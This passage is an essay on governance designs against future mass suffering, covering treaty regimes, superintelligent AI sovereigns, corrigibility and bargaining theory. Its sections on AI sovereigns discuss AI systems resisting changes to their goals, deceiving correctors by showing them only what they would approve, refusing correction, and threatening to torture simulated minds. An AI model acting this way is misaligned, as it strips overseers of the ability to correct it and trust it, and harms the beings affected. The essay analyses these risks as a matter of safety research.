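Governments would be more willing to join a regime they could never leave if each had a veto over changes to it. These vetoes would make the rules very stable. Under Chapter XVIII of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The members have used this procedure to enlarge the Council from 11 seats to 15, but they have never abolished the veto, since all five countries that hold it would have to agree. The Charter's list of permanent members still includes the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991.

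Amending the NPT requires approval from a majority of its members, including every recognised nuclear power and every member on the IAEA's board. Even then, the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

With enough members, unanimity is hard to reach even when nearly everyone is willing. If 130 governments each had an independent 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 27%. Real governments put pressure on one another, so the chance may be higher, but a government that knows its consent is essential may hold out for a better deal.

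A unanimity rule makes both good bans and overlooked cruelties hard to remove, even more so than the three-quarters rule in a world federation. It therefore lowers both the failure rate and the correction rate. The result depends heavily on what the founders happened to care about, much as the result under an immortal dictator depends on who the dictator is.

### Review conferences and sunset clauses

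A review conference forces members to discuss a treaty's problems at regular intervals, but it achieves little if it needs everyone's agreement. In spring 2026 diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks reviewing the NPT without agreeing on a final document, the third such failure in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). One important obstacle was a sentence about Iran. Disputes among a few countries also prevented agreement in 2022, when Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and in 2015, when the United States objected to a proposed conference on the Middle East.

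A sunset clause, which makes a rule expire on a fixed date, is powerful because the rule lapses if members can't agree, instead of staying in force. That is a good way to limit emergency powers but a very bad way to ban torture, because if renewal required unanimity, one government could end the ban by refusing to renew it. Good rules do lapse. For example, New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired after its ten-year term and a five-year extension.

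The NPT required its members to decide by majority after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, which made the ban on spreading nuclear weapons more secure but left no later date when the treaty would come up for renewal.

Finke proposes a compromise for AI in which the limits on training would apply from the start, while a new organisation spent up to five years working out when it would be safe to relax them. If the parties then couldn't agree on the organisation's conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. Finke sees problems with any fixed date, because companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the waiting period preparing for a burst of development, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure.

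The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, avoids some of these difficulties. Once a chemical is on its list, two-thirds of the members can vote to phase it out faster, and the decision binds those who voted against it. A treaty singleton could adopt a similar rule for cruelty, letting a two-thirds majority strengthen protections for sentient beings but requiring near-unanimity to weaken them. Powerful governments might refuse to join on those terms because they couldn't predict which of their industries the majority would restrict.

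### What secure borders allow

A treaty singleton could prevent a lot of suffering by ending war between its members, and with it the danger that one government would torture captives, or threaten to, to coerce another. But each government might remain free to do as it liked at home. The UN Charter generally bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement measures to keep the peace. Many governments would probably demand a similar rule, perhaps without the exception, before they gave up the right to leave.

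Baumann argues that nobody can deter what a well-defended power does inside its own borders. His example, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's post on risk factors, is a civilisation spread across galaxies, whose parts are too far apart to attack one another. A treaty that guaranteed every border would have much the same effect on a single planet.

A treaty singleton that enforced national borders perfectly, and did nothing else, would have stopped the Vietnamese army from invading Cambodia and driving the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979. The Khmer Rouge had killed more than a million people by then. Most UN members condemned the invasion, and the General Assembly let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat.

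Bellamy's survey of mass killings suggests that such rescues are rare, so the loss may be smaller than this example implies. Secure borders also have a benefit. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that strong defence could let local authorities ignore competitive pressure, as could world government or close coordination between states. For example, a country could give its digital workers easy lives without fearing that a harsher and more productive neighbour would conquer it. Secure borders therefore help if competition is the main cause of suffering, but they don't reduce suffering that comes from indifference, and they protect governments that are cruel on purpose.

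The failure and correction rates invented earlier for an open order can also illustrate how separate spheres change the risk. Suppose 200 countries each have a 0.1% yearly chance of entering a state of mass suffering and a 2% yearly chance of leaving it, all independently. In the long run, nine or ten countries would be in that state at any time, and the chance that none was would be less than one in 10,000. A single world state with the same rates would be free of mass suffering about 95% of the time, and the rest of the time the suffering would be everywhere. The average amount of suffering is the same in both cases, but under the treaty regime there would almost always be mass suffering in some countries and almost never in all of them at once.

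The rates would probably differ, because people in a bad country could learn from better ones, publish abroad or escape, any of which would make correction more likely. A treaty could strengthen this effect by requiring every member to let people leave and at least one member to take them in. Such a rule wouldn't help hens, or digital minds whose owners refused to transfer them.

Settling space would increase the potential scale of suffering. If members kept domestic jurisdiction over their settlements, one indifferent government out of 200 might end up with sole control of many planets. The members would need to decide whose rules apply in space before anyone left Earth.

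### A narrow or a wide mandate

A treaty singleton with a narrow mandate, such as controlling weapons or limiting AI, could easily overlook enormous suffering. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training new AIs or only running existing ones. If digital minds can suffer, inspectors would be present in most places where large numbers of them might be suffering, but would approve the work as long as it involved no forbidden training.

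A wide mandate would also cover how people treat sentient beings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space among the problems that will need new laws and institutions. It argues that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade, leaving little time to learn by trial and error. If so, digital minds might already be the basis of the economy by the time a regime that began with weapons considered sentience.

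If inspectors may enter any building where something might be suffering, they have access to almost every building, and a powerful member could accuse a rival of cruelty as a pretext for disarming it. When North Korea left the NPT, its government called the IAEA "a servant and a spokesman for the US" in the *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*. The accusation was self-serving, but if an inspectorate did come to serve one member, the others in a treaty singleton would be unable to withdraw.

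Even narrow powers carry some of this risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips, training runs and researchers. They think the alternative is worse, because uncontrolled development could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate a coordinated halt to AI development as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but "mid" for harmful lock-in. They give the same lock-in rating to regulation as light as today's.

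The worst abuse of a wide mandate would be to order suffering instead of preventing it. If enough governments believed in extreme punishment, they could write it into a common criminal code, and no country could refuse to apply it. A power to forbid a few practices is much harder to misuse this way than a general power over how people treat each other. If Baumann is right about basic rules against deliberate harm, the narrower power might also be enough to prevent the worst cases.

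Baruch's approach to inspection could make such prohibitions easier to enforce. Nobody can yet measure whether a digital mind is in pain, but inspectors could find an unlicensed data centre running a million digital minds, just as they could find a battery cage without knowing how much the hens suffer. Licences would still depend on a best guess about which minds can suffer, and the companies running those minds would have a strong incentive to influence that guess.

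## A superintelligent AI as sovereign

Even a strict treaty regime leaves decisions to people, but an AI sovereign would make them itself. Nobody could vote it out or outlive it. Whether it caused vast suffering would depend mostly on its goals and whether anyone could change them.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

A sovereign, in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is an AI that has an open-ended mandate, such as keeping the peace or making lives go well, and decides for itself what to do next. An oracle, by contrast, waits for questions, and a genie waits for commands. All three could be equally intelligent.

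An oracle or genie that obeys a human master doesn't rule anyone. The world would be a dictatorship if one person owned the only genie, but it might still be a democracy if a parliament owned it. Whether an AI is sovereign depends on who has the final say when people give it an order it thinks is wrong, not on its official title.

Bostrom thinks genies and sovereigns differ less than they seem. A useful genie can't take commands literally, because someone who asks it to end hunger doesn't want it to do so by killing the hungry. It has to work out what its master means, so it makes many of the decisions itself. A genie told to "keep the world safe for the next hundred years" would be a sovereign for that period.

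An AI could become sovereign without anyone deciding that it should. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in November 2026 that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and he called handing over control a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026).

### A ruler that people hardly notice

Bostrom thinks a machine government needn't be the huge, rigid bureaucracy that people tend to imagine. Human bureaucracies often lack imagination, micromanage and try to expand their own powers, but a superintelligent machine needn't have any of these faults. If it enforced only a few background conditions, people could vote, trade and argue with their neighbours much as before. But if somebody tried to build a doomsday weapon, the machine might prevent them from getting the parts.

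Much depends on the background conditions. Sotala and Gloor imagine developers who tell the first superintelligence to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee that some people used the opportunity for widespread cruelty. If one person in a million did, there would be about 8,000 such places, and the AI would be protecting all of them from interference. The same AI could instead enforce a ban on extreme suffering everywhere and still leave people free to do almost anything else.

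### The case for an AI sovereign

An AI doesn't have to enjoy dominating others, hold grudges or believe that wrongdoers deserve pain. It wouldn't need to let a punitive party run the prisons in exchange for support in parliament. It has no ambitious heirs, and because it doesn't age, a kind AI wouldn't leave its powers to a cruel successor. Error correction and comparisons between copies could protect its values from random drift.

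A superintelligent AI could still be cruel. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that training could select for a willingness to harm others, much as evolution did in humans. An AI could also learn vengefulness from the human writing it is trained on, as an early version of Bing's chatbot seemed to.

A superintelligent ruler could also do things that no human government can. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, expect that superintelligence could greatly improve health and well-being and stop ageing from limiting people's lives. An AI with worldwide authority could set one minimum standard for the treatment of digital workers, ending the competition between countries that Bostrom and colleagues fear would erode such protections. It might also build workers that don't need protecting. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher David Pearce's idea of "gradients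 of bliss", in which a mind moves between more and less pleasant states and never has to be in pain.

The gains could be greatest for wild animals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, future civilisations might leave natural suffering alone because they didn't care about it, had other priorities, or feared that intervening would make things worse. That fear is sensible for humans, who understand ecosystems poorly. A superintelligence could predict the effects of a vaccine or a contraceptive far better, so it would have less reason to hold back if it cared about the animals' suffering.

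It would also have to reach the animals on other planets, and settling space to relieve their suffering would put the settlers in a position to cause much more of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks it is safer to make future civilisations willing to help if they are settling space anyway than to encourage them to settle space for the animals' sake.

### An AI that doesn't care about anyone

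The usual example of an AI with values unrelated to ours is one that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Sotala and Gloor describe several ways such an AI might cause enormous suffering without hating anyone.

One way a sovereign AI could cause suffering is through its workforce. A superintelligence that spread across galaxies would need vast numbers of robots and subordinate programs. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that it may be the simplest way to do so. If pain were also the most efficient way to control workers, an AI indifferent to suffering would use it. They call the programs that would suffer as a result "suffering subroutines".

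These workers might not get any pleasure in return. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, as when fear makes an animal run, while positive emotions such as joy encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI running a command economy would benefit from the predictable reactions but might have no use for workers who made friends or gathered their own resources, so it could end up with workers that feel fear but never joy.

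How bad this would be depends on how complex a mind has to be to suffer. If suffering requires a sophisticated model of oneself, few subroutines would suffer, but if very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI could create huge numbers of them without noticing. The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because evolution can only modify existing animals, whereas a superintelligence could design a worker from scratch and might find something that works better than pain.

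Another danger is what Bostrom calls "mind crime", the mistreatment of minds inside an AI's computations. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to study human psychology, and then delete them. It might also repeatedly simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligence evolves, re-creating hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering in each run.

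An AI could also create minds to use as hostages. If an opponent cared about suffering, the AI could threaten to torture simulated people unless it got its way. This is mostly a danger before a singleton exists, because afterwards the AI has no one to threaten unless it meets another civilisation.

None of these dangers requires an AI with values as alien as a love of paperclips. An AI that cared only about humans could treat all other minds the same way, and so could a classical utilitarian AI that wanted to colonise space as soon as possible. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. At that rate, a day's delay loses nearly 10^19. An AI that took the estimate literally would send out suffering robots today rather than wait until tomorrow to send contented ones.

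### An AI that is almost right

Making an AI's values closer to ours may not reduce suffering. Sotala and Gloor use Bostrom's term "flawed realisation" for an outcome in which an AI gets human values mostly right but has a flaw that ruins the result. They give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that learned its values from the historical record could give too much weight to such concerns about propriety and too little to the pain.

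The writer Brian Tomasik develops the worry in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. A paperclip maximiser is indifferent to sentient beings and has little use for minds like ours, but an AI that cares about sentient beings will probably create a great many of them. A small mistake in its goals for them could therefore be worse than indifference.

Tomasik describes two such mistakes. In the simpler one, engineers give the AI a perfect description of human values, but a plus sign somewhere becomes a minus sign. The AI then tries to produce as much as possible of what people most want to avoid. In the other, less extreme mistake, the AI tries to fill the universe with happy minds but misunderstands happiness, and the minds it creates have something like severe depression or schizophrenia. Tomasik thinks there would be far less suffering per mind in this case, because the AI isn't trying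 to cause any.

The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a real sign error at OpenAI, where a bug made a language model seek out the responses that people rated worst. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) explains that the bug reversed two signs at once. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty that kept the model's language natural, so the model wrote fluent text of the kind that raters had marked down. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the bug only after the run had finished.

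Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show why a tiny chance of such an error could matter. He assumes that the future will by default contain one millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that cares about suffering can at best remove that millionth, but if its values are reversed, it produces the maximum. Making an AI care about suffering therefore does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million.

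By the same reasoning, persuading people to care about a new group could backfire. If an AI learned from us that insects matter and its values were then reversed, it would torture insects too. Tomasik still thinks it is probably very good to have more people who care about suffering, especially if they study problems like this one, but he is less sure about writing that concern explicitly into an AI.

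Tomasik also thinks research on giving AI human values might increase this risk before reducing it. Without any such research, AIs wouldn't be aimed at human values and so couldn't narrowly miss them, while perfect research would prevent any miss. The risk is greatest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether we have passed that point.

### Doubts about the near-miss argument

Engineers could meet the one-in-a-million threshold by combining several checks. If three teams specified the AI's values separately, and each had an independent 1% chance of missing a reversed sign, the chance that all three missed it would be one in a million. Independence would be hard to achieve, though, because the teams might rely on the same software or the same AI assistant.

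A complete reversal of values is also a very specific mistake, and in the OpenAI case it took two errors that happened to fit together. Most ways of damaging a complicated set of values would probably leave an AI with incoherent or useless aims, which might cause little more suffering than an indifferent AI would.

An indifferent AI may also be worse than the near-miss argument assumes. Tomasik points out that an AI which misunderstood happiness might still know that people hate being tortured or eaten alive, and avoid creating minds in those conditions. A paperclip maximiser would have no such reason to avoid them in its simulations. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might also create far fewer sentient beings than one that understood us perfectly. Tomasik has no firm view on which kind of AI would cause more suffering overall. The near-miss argument does show that an AI closer to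 human values isn't necessarily safer, which is reason enough to guard against the worst mistakes separately.

Sotala and Gloor report a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, that engineers never give an AI a complete description of human values. If the AI has no concept of a fate worse than death, flipping the sign of its goals can't make it pursue one. The AI would also be harder for a rival to blackmail. But it might fail to recognise terrible suffering that its makers hadn't mentioned, so the proposal suits an AI with a narrow task much better than one that rules the world.

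### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky also made the best-known proposal for a sovereign's goals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he suggested that an AI should work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, and then act where those wishes agree. It should not act on our present wishes or its programmers' moral theory.

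Suppose someone buys eggs from caged hens because they want cheap eggs. If they had seen the cages, learned what hens can feel and thought about it for a year, they might want the cages gone even if eggs cost more. An AI that acted on this more informed wish could end factory farming without waiting for a majority to vote for it.

*The moral blind spot in AI governance* raises the objection that aligning powerful AI with today's flawed values and practices could lock in our moral blind spots. The proposal is an attractive answer to that objection, but it could lead to mass suffering in other ways.

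The most obvious problem is that reflection might not make everybody kinder. Some sadists and fanatics might keep their views however long they thought. Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement gives some protection, since a minority that still wanted eternal punishment couldn't impose it. He also wanted people's wishes to block an action more easily than they could bring one about. But under that rule, a minority that valued untouched nature might stop the AI from helping wild animals, much as a single government can hold up reform under a unanimity rule.

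Animals and digital minds are also in a weak position because Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of living humans, so other beings would count only as much as the improved humans cared about them. Those humans might care a great deal, but if they didn't, no one else would be able to object on the other beings' behalf.

The calculation itself could be dangerous. To predict what billions of people would conclude after long reflection, an AI might simulate them in great detail. If the simulations were conscious, the AI would be committing mind crime before it had worked out what people think of mind crime.

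The imagined people's conclusions probably depend on the method. People who hear the same arguments in a different order may reach different conclusions, so the programmers have to decide which arguments the imagined people hear, in what order, and when to stop. These are moral choices, and nobody could check the result against what humanity would have thought. If the method is flawed, the AI becomes another near miss, with the added problem that it can dismiss any complaint by saying that wiser versions of the complainers would disagree.

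### Who may correct it?

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that such an AI judges every plan by its current goals, so a plan that lets people replace them will usually look bad to it. Its makers would therefore have to build in a willingness to accept correction, which researchers call corrigibility.

If they succeed, the AI is only as good as whoever is allowed to correct it. If a committee can change its values at any time, the committee has final authority, and all the dangers of an oligarchy return. For example, if a sadist takes over the committee, the AI will help the sadist.

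Suppose instead that the AI refuses all correction. No sadist can corrupt it, but any error its makers left in becomes permanent.

Some invented numbers show how the balance can change with time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI's original values contain a terrible error. An AI that refuses correction then has a 10% chance of causing permanent mass suffering. If the AI accepts correction, and its correctors would quickly find and fix nine out of ten such errors, the initial risk falls to 1%. But each year there is also a 0.1% chance that somebody permanently gains the power to correct the AI and uses that power to cause mass suffering.

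The correctable AI starts ten times safer, but its total risk grows every year, passing 10% after about 95 years and reaching about 64% after a thousand. If a good group could later win the power back, the correctable AI would keep its advantage for longer. The example suggests that correction is most valuable early, when people are still discovering what the AI's makers got wrong, and that an unlimited power to rewrite its values becomes more of a liability over time. However, some errors won't show up early. For example, a mistake about digital minds might do no harm until there were trillions of them.

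Formal authority to correct a superintelligence may also give people little control over it. If it wanted to keep its values, it could persuade its correctors that nothing was wrong, or show them only what they would approve of. They might hold that authority for centuries without ever seeing a reason to use it.

### What developers ask of their AIs today

No leading developer says it is building a sovereign, but the documents that describe how today's AIs should behave already take positions on when an AI should follow its own judgement.

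OpenAI revised its main document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI sets boundaries, application developers give directions within them, and users direct the work within the remaining limits. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need both faithfulness to human oversight and good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

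OpenAI's updated Model Spec limits how far a model may act on what people would want if they thought harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that tells the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked facts or more time to think, and to raise these things when appropriate. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. According to the Spec, a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" is "risking paternalism or worse". An AI that ruled by extrapolated volition would act on such predictions for the whole world, which the Spec forbids a chatbot to do with one user's angry email. The Spec also tells the model to support correction and shutdown, and to report any sign that human oversight has failed.

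OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the revision, explains part of the reasoning. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone.

Anthropic, which makes the AI Claude, relies more on character. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares Claude to a person with good personal values who is extremely good at their job. For now, the document asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even where Claude's broader ethics conflict with this, though it may object to an instruction or refuse to take part. A few prohibitions are absolute, including bans on killing or disempowering humanity (Semafor, *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI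 'constitution'*, 2026) and on helping with biological weapons (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026). Azar adds that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, for example to rank Claude's responses.

People disagree about whether an AI should love humanity or comply with instructions. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI treated "love humanity" as a matter of style and dropped it from its Spec. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and has nothing to do with loving humanity. Compliance seems the safer aim while many people share control of AI and can restrain each other. It would offer much less protection under a world dictator, because the AI would follow the dictator's orders. An AI that loved humanity might refuse those orders, but love of humanity, taken literally, doesn't extend to hens or other animals.

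OpenAI has also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026. According to Downes (2026), whose commentary has the same title, the limits would "evolve", and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But even limits that kept rising could delay an AI that nobody can overrule, if somebody enforced them.

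Developers can't yet reliably give AI models the values they choose. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't fully reflect the Spec. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve "the quality of its alignment". These companies can test a model, find a fault and retrain it. The makers of a sovereign that refused correction would lose that option once it took power, which is a strong reason not to build one with anything like today's methods.

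### Designs between obedience and independence

A limited mandate is one way to soften the dilemma. The AI might only prevent war, stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence and enforce a ban on extreme suffering, while human institutions decided everything else. Such an AI is unlikely to fill the universe with miserable minds by mistake, because it wouldn't be trying to fill it with happy ones. But its methods could still cause suffering. For example, an AI responsible only for security might simulate billions of people to predict which of them would become dangerous. The mandate would therefore have to limit the AI's computing power and methods as well as its goals. An AI with this mandate would also do nothing for wild animals.

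Fixed prohibitions protect people from the committee that can correct the AI. If the AI will never create or torture suffering minds, whoever orders it to, a sadist who captures the committee gains much less. A prohibition on what the AI itself may do is safer than a goal of minimising suffering, since an AI with that goal might decide to kill everything that can feel. The prohibition's weak point is its definition of suffering. If the AI's makers wrongly decided that some kind of digital mind can't suffer, a prohibition that nobody could amend would leave those minds unprotected forever. People should therefore be able to extend the prohibition to protect new kinds of beings, but not to remove protection from any.

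Sotala and Gloor suggest a further safeguard, a simpler "fallback goal" that the AI adopts if its main values fail certain safety tests. It is hard to agree on the tests and to make sure that the AI switches goals when it should. If the AI has rivals, they also advise against a fallback goal of reducing suffering, because a rival could then coerce the AI by threatening to create suffering.

Sharing the power to amend makes it harder to capture. Suppose five people hold it, and each independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If all five must agree to a change, the chance that they are all corrupt is one in 100,000, but there is a 41% chance that at least one is corrupt and could block every good correction. If three votes are enough, corrupt members need a majority either to force a change or to block one, and the chance that they have it is about 0.9%. A majority rule therefore looks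 better here, though these figures mean little if all five get their information from the AI they are supposed to judge.

A 20-year wait before any change took effect would give people time to resist a coup, but it would also prolong any abuse they discovered by 20 years. It would make more sense to let the correctors stop a practice immediately and require the long wait only when they wanted to permit something the AI currently forbids. Yudkowsky considered an even narrower power for his own proposal, a "last judge" who could look at the outcome once and only approve or veto it as a whole.

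Stopping a sovereign altogether is harder, because the world may depend on it for security. If it switched off, whoever seized its weapons first could become the next ruler. It would need a caretaker mode in which it kept preventing war and torture but started nothing new. Its correctors would need to practise putting it into that mode while human police and armies were still strong enough to cope if it refused.

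## A compromise among many value systems

An AI sovereign could get its aims from a bargain among the people who hold power, as in a compromise singleton. Such a bargain starts from what the parties want now, whereas coherent extrapolated volition starts from what they would want on reflection. It also weights people by their power rather than equally, as an election does, which seems bad for the weak. However, people who care about suffering often ask for things that would require very little sacrifice from everyone else, and a bargain may deliver those things more reliably than a fight.

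### How a bargain can beat a fight

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner decide the whole future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has a 50% chance of winning, so the expected value for each is 50.

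The two sides can do better because they don't care equally about every animal. The ecologists may care more about large animals and a variety of species than about the number of termites. Some ecologists might accept lifelike robots or painless simulations. The welfarists could therefore remove about 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every kind. If the ecologists considered this outcome 60% as good as victory, each side would be certain to get 60% of the value of victory, instead of 50% on average.

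The gain from compromise comes from diminishing returns. Each side satisfies its most important wishes first, so the last part of a total victory is worth little to the winner but a lot to the loser. People who dislike risk gain even more. Someone who wants only to live forever needs a tiny part of the universe, and a deal could make it almost certain that they get it.

In *Moral Trade* (2015), Ord defines moral trade as any trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In his example, Victoria cares most about animals, while Paul cares about global poverty and not about animals. She gives 1% of her income to the poor in exchange for his giving up meat, and both think the world is better for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a similar trade on a much larger scale, in which people with ordinary tastes get the Milky Way and utilitarians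 get the other galaxies. Some parties could share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create a society of blissful, wise beings.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* treats the degree of cooperation as one of the most important influences on future suffering. Its guess is that a race to build AGI could be 10% to 1,000% worse than a slow and cooperative path. That range is too wide to be very useful as an estimate, but it is plausible that a race would be worse because people in a race build whatever works first, and creatures without power suffer the consequences.

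### When there is nothing to gain

If two parties want exactly opposite things, any gain for one is a loss for the other. Compromise also offers little if they want different things from the same resources and neither has diminishing returns. In Tomasik's example, a paperclip maximiser has a two-thirds chance of defeating a staple maximiser, which has a one-third chance of winning. Apart from the losses caused by fighting, both are indifferent between fighting and dividing the universe two to one.

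A compromise is worse than a gamble for people who see increasing returns to resources. Suppose someone believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To them, a 50% chance of getting all reachable matter, M, is worth M²/2 on average, while a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

Sacred values are a more familiar obstacle. When people regard something as sacred, offering them money can make them less willing to give it up, though they may concede one sacred value in exchange for another. A faction that regards punishing the wicked as sacred probably wouldn't give that up in exchange for galaxies.

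Similar values don't guarantee a deal either. Forethought gives the example of two people who care most about worship but have different gods. Both have more to gain from trading with an environmentalist than with each other.

Parties must also trust each other. Ord distinguishes trust that the other side is keeping its promise from trust that it wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. Inspections and deposits can help establish the first kind. The second is harder to establish, since Victoria can't check whether Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway.

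### The disagreement point

Any bargain depends on what each party would get without one, called the disagreement point. In Tomasik's example it is 50 for each side. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, it would be 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists, and neither side would accept a bargain that gave it less than that.

Many bargains may still be better for both sides. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that three assumptions are enough to select one of them:

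- The parties never settle for a bargain if another would be better for both.
- If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- If they would choose a bargain from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that includes it.

Only one bargain satisfies all three, the one with the largest product of gains, where each party measures its gain from the disagreement point.

Tomasik applies this to an invented curve of possible deals, E = 100 − W²/100, where E is the ecologists' score and W is the welfarists'. With odds of 80 to 20 in the ecologists' favour, the best deal maximises (W − 20)(E − 80). That gives the welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89. Both do better than they would by fighting, but the stronger side still gets far more.

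Nash's solution doesn't account for how strongly one party feels compared with another. Each party's scale is arbitrary, and doubling all the numbers on one scale doesn't change which bargain has the largest product of gains. In Nash's example of two people bartering goods, one gains 12 on his scale and the other gains 5 on his, but these numbers don't show who did better. A faction desperate to prevent torture therefore gets no extra weight for its desperation, and the victims' pain counts only if some party cares about it.

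### Three factions and a painful process

A hypothetical example shows how much a small faction can achieve. Three factions have a 60%, a 35% and a 5% chance of winning control of everything. The two larger factions want resources for their own projects, and each scores an outcome by the percentage of all resources it gets. The smallest wants only to ban a painful industrial process, which the other two don't mind. The ban would mean giving up 1% of all resources.

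If the winner takes all, the largest faction can expect 60% of resources and the middle one 35%, and the ban has a 5% chance. Alternatively, the smallest faction could give up its chance of winning in return for the ban, leaving the other two 99% of resources to divide. If they divided these in proportion to their power, they would get about 62.5% and 36.5%, more than either could expect from a fight.

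The larger factions agree to the ban because it takes 1% of their resources and removes a 5% risk of losing everything. In this simple case, a faction can secure any protection that takes a smaller share of resources than the faction's share of power. A faction with 5% of the power couldn't secure a complete ban that took 10% of resources, though it might get a partial one.

The smallest faction does need something to bargain with. If everybody knew that it would hand the remaining 99% to the others after winning, they would have almost nothing to fear from its victory. They could expect about 63.1 and 36.8 by fighting, so they would refuse the deal.

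Now suppose that the largest faction makes a threat. If there is no deal and it wins, it will run the painful process at ten times the present scale. On the smallest faction's scale, a complete ban is worth 100, the present situation 0 and the threatened one −900. Its expected score without a deal falls from 5 to −535:

0.05 × 100 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.60 × (−900) = −535

The smallest faction would now give up its chance of winning just to keep things as they are. The other factions divide all the resources among themselves, and the process continues. They would do the same if the smallest faction had no power.

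| | Largest faction | Middle faction | Chance of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 60 | 35 | 5% |
| Deal without threats | 62.5 | 36.5 | 100% |
| Deal under the threat | 63.2 | 36.8 | 0% |
| Smallest faction has no power | 63.2 | 36.8 | 0% |

Nash's solution would divide the gains slightly differently, giving 62 and 37 in the deal without threats, but it leads to the same decision on the ban in every bargain. The threat leaves the smallest faction worse off than a fight without threats would, even if nobody carries it out. If talks collapsed and the factions fought, expected suffering would be more than six times today's level.

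### What threats do to a bargain

Nash's original theory assumed that neither party could affect the other without the other's consent, which rules out threats. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended it to situations where threats can play a role. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes the extended theory in two stages. Each player first declares what it will do if talks fail, and these threats set the disagreement point. The players then cooperate and share the gains over that point.

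In their small example, the first player chooses a row and the second chooses a column. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The two players can share at most 3 points, and the solution gives 2 to the first player and 1 to the second. It doesn't give them 1.5 each, even though both can guarantee themselves 0, because the first player can end up one point ahead by choosing the top row, whatever the second player does. The second player has no equivalent move. A party's share depends on how much it can hurt the other compared with how much it hurts itself.

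A threat can be painful to carry out, so the other side may not believe it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that this is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

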